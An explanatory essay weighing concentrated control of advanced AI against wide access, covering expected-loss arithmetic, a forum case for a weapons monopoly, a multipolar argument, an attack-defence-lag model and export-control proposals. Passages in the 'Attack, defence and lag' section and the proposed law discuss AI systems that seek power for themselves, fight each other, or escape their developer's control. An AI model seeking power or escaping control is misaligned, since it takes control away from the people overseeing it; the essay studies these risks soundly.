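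80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* accepts that concentration could make some disasters less likely. A sole developer would have no rivals to race, so it would have less reason to neglect safety, and far fewer people could use AI to misuse biology. But the struggle to become the sole developer might first make everyone more reckless.

In both outcomes, people with little money or influence bear most of the losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the warning that the global south is "incredibly vulnerable" if the global north holds most AI resources. A clinic in a poor country might lose its records to a gang under wide access, or be unable to afford the best diagnostic AI under concentrated control. A law can make banks refund fraud victims, but it's much harder to compensate people for losing their say in government.

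Political freedom is usually a reason to prefer wide access. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 while nobody could check their power. Rulers who felt completely secure would have no reason to keep their promises, though they might feel less need to silence critics.

Mistakes are also easier to correct under wide access than under concentrated control, with the major exception of a disaster that leaves nobody to correct it. Concentrated power isn't always permanent, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Automation is one possible reason, since rulers would no longer need workers or soldiers, and AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death.

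### What facts can't settle

People could agree on every probability and still disagree about how bad each outcome is. Imagine that wide access carries a 10% risk of extinction. Concentration reduces that risk to 2% but adds a 40% chance that a few people rule forever while everyone else lives in comfort. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and permanent rule as a loss of v, the expected losses are 0.10 for wide access and 0.02 + 0.40v for concentration. These are equal when v is 0.2, so wide access has the lower expected loss if permanent rule is more than a fifth as bad as extinction.

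Someone should therefore prefer concentration if they think such rule would be less than a fifth as bad as extinction, and wide access if they think it would be worse than that. People who care mainly about comfort and survival might choose a low v, while those who value self-government, or worry that the rulers' moral errors would become permanent, might choose a high one. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

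Most of the other disagreements are about facts, such as whether air filters and vaccines can stop an engineered epidemic and whether voters could still remove a government that had an automated army.

### A monopoly on the worst weapons

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post written in two hours to test some ideas, makes an unusually direct case for monopoly. It assumes that superhuman AI will make some weapons cheap and nearly impossible to defend against, and that falling training costs will eventually bring such AI within reach of terrorists.

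Threats of retaliation can restrain a few nuclear states, but they become unreliable when there are many actors and some are willing to die. The author concludes that the only realistic defence is to keep the weapons from spreading, which requires an authority much stronger than everyone else. The American and Chinese governments would probably take this role. Others could still use AI, for example to develop medicines, but only versions that refused to help with weapons.

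The author then argues that this would "probably" be acceptable even if a handful of people held all the power. AI might make generosity extremely cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of it would equal today's world income, so a few mildly altruistic rulers could keep everyone comfortable. If other rulers tried to stop them, the altruists could threaten to retaliate with the same weapons, much as North Korea deters the far stronger United States.

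The main reply on the forum is that people also enjoy having power over others, and many want this more than they want to be kind. North Korea's weapons protect its government, but its citizens have no similar way to threaten it. The replier also doubts that a handful of people could ever defeat a powerful state, but he thinks they could harm it and that this would be desirable. He attributes democracy to firearms, which let peasants kill knights and so forced rulers to take ordinary people seriously.

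The historical link between guns and democracy is doubtful. China had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained a monarchy for another thousand years, and Canada is a stable democracy with far fewer guns per person than the United States. Also, a rifle can be used against a ruler alone, whereas a contagious disease would kill the ruler's subjects too.

The objection to relying on generosity is much stronger. In a similar discussion, Choussat observes that technology executives could ruin many of their users' lives by revealing private information but very rarely do. This is some evidence of restraint, but those executives still face courts, journalists and competitors, and the rulers in the forum post might not.

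The case for monopoly therefore depends mainly on whether a cheap weapon could destroy civilisation despite every affordable defence. If no such weapon is possible, the danger doesn't justify giving anyone so much power. But people who value freedom still have to explain how, if one is possible, they would keep the weapon from the few who would use it.

### The case against a single controller

The Foresight Institute's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* examines the dangers of one organisation controlling the most advanced AI, which it calls a unipolar outcome. A multipolar outcome has several independent powers. A single controlling organisation could permanently impose its values on everyone. Leading it would also be the most valuable job in the world, so ambitious people would fight for it and the most ruthless would have an advantage.

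A single controller would also be a single point of failure, and it might put less effort into testing its AI than many independent groups would together. If each group had a 30% chance of noticing a hidden fault, one group would miss it 70% of the time, but ten independent groups would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The benefit would be smaller if the groups all used the same tests.

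Rivals might also start a war to prevent one country from taking control. This objection applies even if whoever took control would have ruled well, because the war would come first. A joint American and Chinese monopoly would reduce the danger by including the two most likely rivals, but other nuclear states might still feel threatened.

The institute concedes that a world of many powers has serious problems. Dangerous biotechnology and hacking tools could spread, one power might keep trying to overthrow the others, and competition could force everyone into choices that nobody wanted. It concludes only that this world might be the lesser evil and deserves more study. The institute funds work on such alternatives, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

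### Attack, defence and lag

In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first very powerful AI system could defeat the second. They consider systems that seek power for themselves, but similar reasoning applies to rival governments with obedient AI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several advanced AI systems to one with a single dominant system. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single dominant system probably would not share them, but about ten out of 100 systems would. If the chances were independent, the probability that none of the 100 did would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. But this helps only if a few friendly systems can protect people from the rest. If one hostile system is enough to cause a catastrophe, having 100 systems makes a catastrophe more likely. Kirk-Giannini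 and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also die as bystanders in a long conflict between AI systems.

Their basic model uses three lengths of time. The leader needs A days to prepare and carry out an attack. The follower needs D days to prepare its defence but starts L days later. The leader wins if

A < L + D.

In one example, the attack takes 100 days (A), the defence takes 50 days (D) and the follower lags by 51 days (L). The follower's defence would be ready on day 101, one day after the attack, so a single power wins. In a second version, both sides have fewer resources, so attack and defence take 50% longer, but the lag is unchanged. The attack comes on day 150 and the defence is ready on day 126, so both powers survive.

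Small changes can reverse the result. In the first example, cutting the defence time from 50 days to 48 would also save the follower. Faster AI could be dangerous even if it sped up attack and defence equally. If attack took ten days and defence five, but the lag stayed at 51 days, the follower would be ready on day 56, more than six weeks too late. A diffusion lag that seems tolerable in 2026 could therefore let one power win later.

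The basic model assumes that an attack always succeeds against an unprepared rival and never against a prepared one. Each side acts only once, and the sides can't bargain. In later versions, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the leader consider what it would lose if its attack failed, and add more rivals and uncertainty about who is ahead. These changes generally make attacking less attractive.

The model also leaves out attackers who want destruction rather than control. Two powers that can't defeat each other might both lose most of their people to a terrorist's pathogen. The model can therefore help explain when power concentrates, but it can't show whether wide access would be safe.

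### How each outcome turns into the other

Demand for central control can grow without a disaster, though a disaster is the most obvious way for wide access to end. In November 2026, Congress was considering the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of advanced AI. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) supports stopping frontier development but argues that this doesn't require banning open models. The writer works for a company that serves such models and so benefits from this distinction, but it is real, because a pause could leave the public with every model it already had.

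Emergency powers sometimes outlast the emergency. Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Special Powers Act during the violence of 1922. The act let the government imprison people without trial and was due to expire after a year. Parliament kept renewing it and made it permanent in 1933, and it stayed in force until 1973.

Britain eventually gave up another emergency power, the compulsory identity cards it introduced when war began in 1939 and kept after it ended. In 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticised the police for routinely demanding the cards, and a new government abolished them in 1952.

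Everybody had to carry an identity card, so most voters had a reason to want the cards gone. Northern Ireland's government used the Special Powers Act mainly against a Catholic minority that couldn't outvote the governing party. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that AI controls aimed at a small or unpopular group could last longer than controls that affect everyone. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends expiry dates for the authority people give to AI systems, and governments could put similar dates on emergency controls. The Special Powers Act had an expiry date too, but it didn't help the Catholic minority, who lacked the votes to enforce it.

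Central control can also break down. A thief can leak the weights, or developers can train a model on computers at many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this could make training harder to detect and shut down, though it might also reduce harmful concentrations of power. Abuse of central control gives people a reason to look for alternatives, as the American order of June 2026 did for governments that relied on Anthropic's models.

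Rivalry can push companies and governments to release AI models or to restrict them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their models but gained trust and users around the world. A company that is behind has good reason to make that trade, but less reason once it catches up. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing's proposed export controls signal that it could cut off the supply of open models, not that it has decided to.

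Wide access might therefore come and go. To take invented figures, if periods of wide access lasted 20 years on average and temporary clampdowns lasted ten, people would have wide access two thirds of the time. If each clampdown had a one in ten chance of becoming permanent, permanent control would begin after about 290 years on average. If the chance were one in two, it would begin after about 50 years. Wide access would soon end for good only if clampdowns often became permanent.

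The evidence so far doesn't show that they do. The June order lasted 18 days. But neither that order nor the British cases involved a government that could replace its police and soldiers with AI, so both may be poor guides to later clampdowns.

The claim is more convincing for new models than for old ones, because access to frontier models could end suddenly, while access to any capability developers had already published would probably last for decades.

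### Arrangements in between

Governments can also mix the two approaches, though someone still has to decide which capabilities are safe to share widely. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing AI capabilities widely when that is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

One answer is to allow open models below a danger threshold and control those above it. China's draft export rules of October 2026 set such thresholds, though not necessarily for safety reasons. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the rules would cover models trained with 10²⁶ operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models among the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use some of these models as online services. Chinese officials would decide which exports to license.

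Such thresholds measure size and rank, which are poor indicators of danger. As training becomes more efficient, developers could reach a dangerous capability without crossing the computing threshold. A model also doesn't become safer when ten better ones are released and it drops out of the ranking. Direct tests of dangerous skills would work better, with a margin for what users might add by retraining the model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public, so testers have to finish before publication.

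Anthropic has proposed an American law that would require a court order to stop the distribution of a dangerous AI model. According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تُقدّم مشروع قانون لوقف نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المهددة بكارثة وشيكة* (2026), the draft covers models that pose an imminent risk to more than 50 lives or of more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then seek the order. This would make it harder for a minister to shut down a model arbitrarily, but it would fail if evaluators missed the danger or if people had already downloaded the weights.

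A second approach is to release models in stages, so that defenders get them before everyone else. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a voluntary bargain in which American developers could cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had judged each one safe enough to publish.

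The institute admits that few models may be suitable, since each has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to release. The plan would fail if no model met both conditions, or if the leading developers valued legal protection less than keeping their models closed. Any staged release also fails if a foreign rival publishes an equivalent model first, or if defenders don't use the extra time.

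Shared public defences, such as cleaner air, disease monitoring and free security updates, are useful whether access is wide or narrow, and they shorten D in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Legislatures would decide how much to spend, and health and security agencies would decide where. Giving several agencies their own systems would avoid a single point of failure, though *resilience via fragmented power* acknowledges that spreading power and keeping spare systems cost more.

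The most likely cause of failure is a long period without a major attack. If the chance of one were 2% each year, the chance of none in ten years would be 82% (0.98¹⁰), and politicians might cut a programme that seemed to have achieved nothing. Building codes and product rules could make some of the protection last longer, because they would require owners to keep filtering air and updating software and wouldn't need a new budget vote every year.
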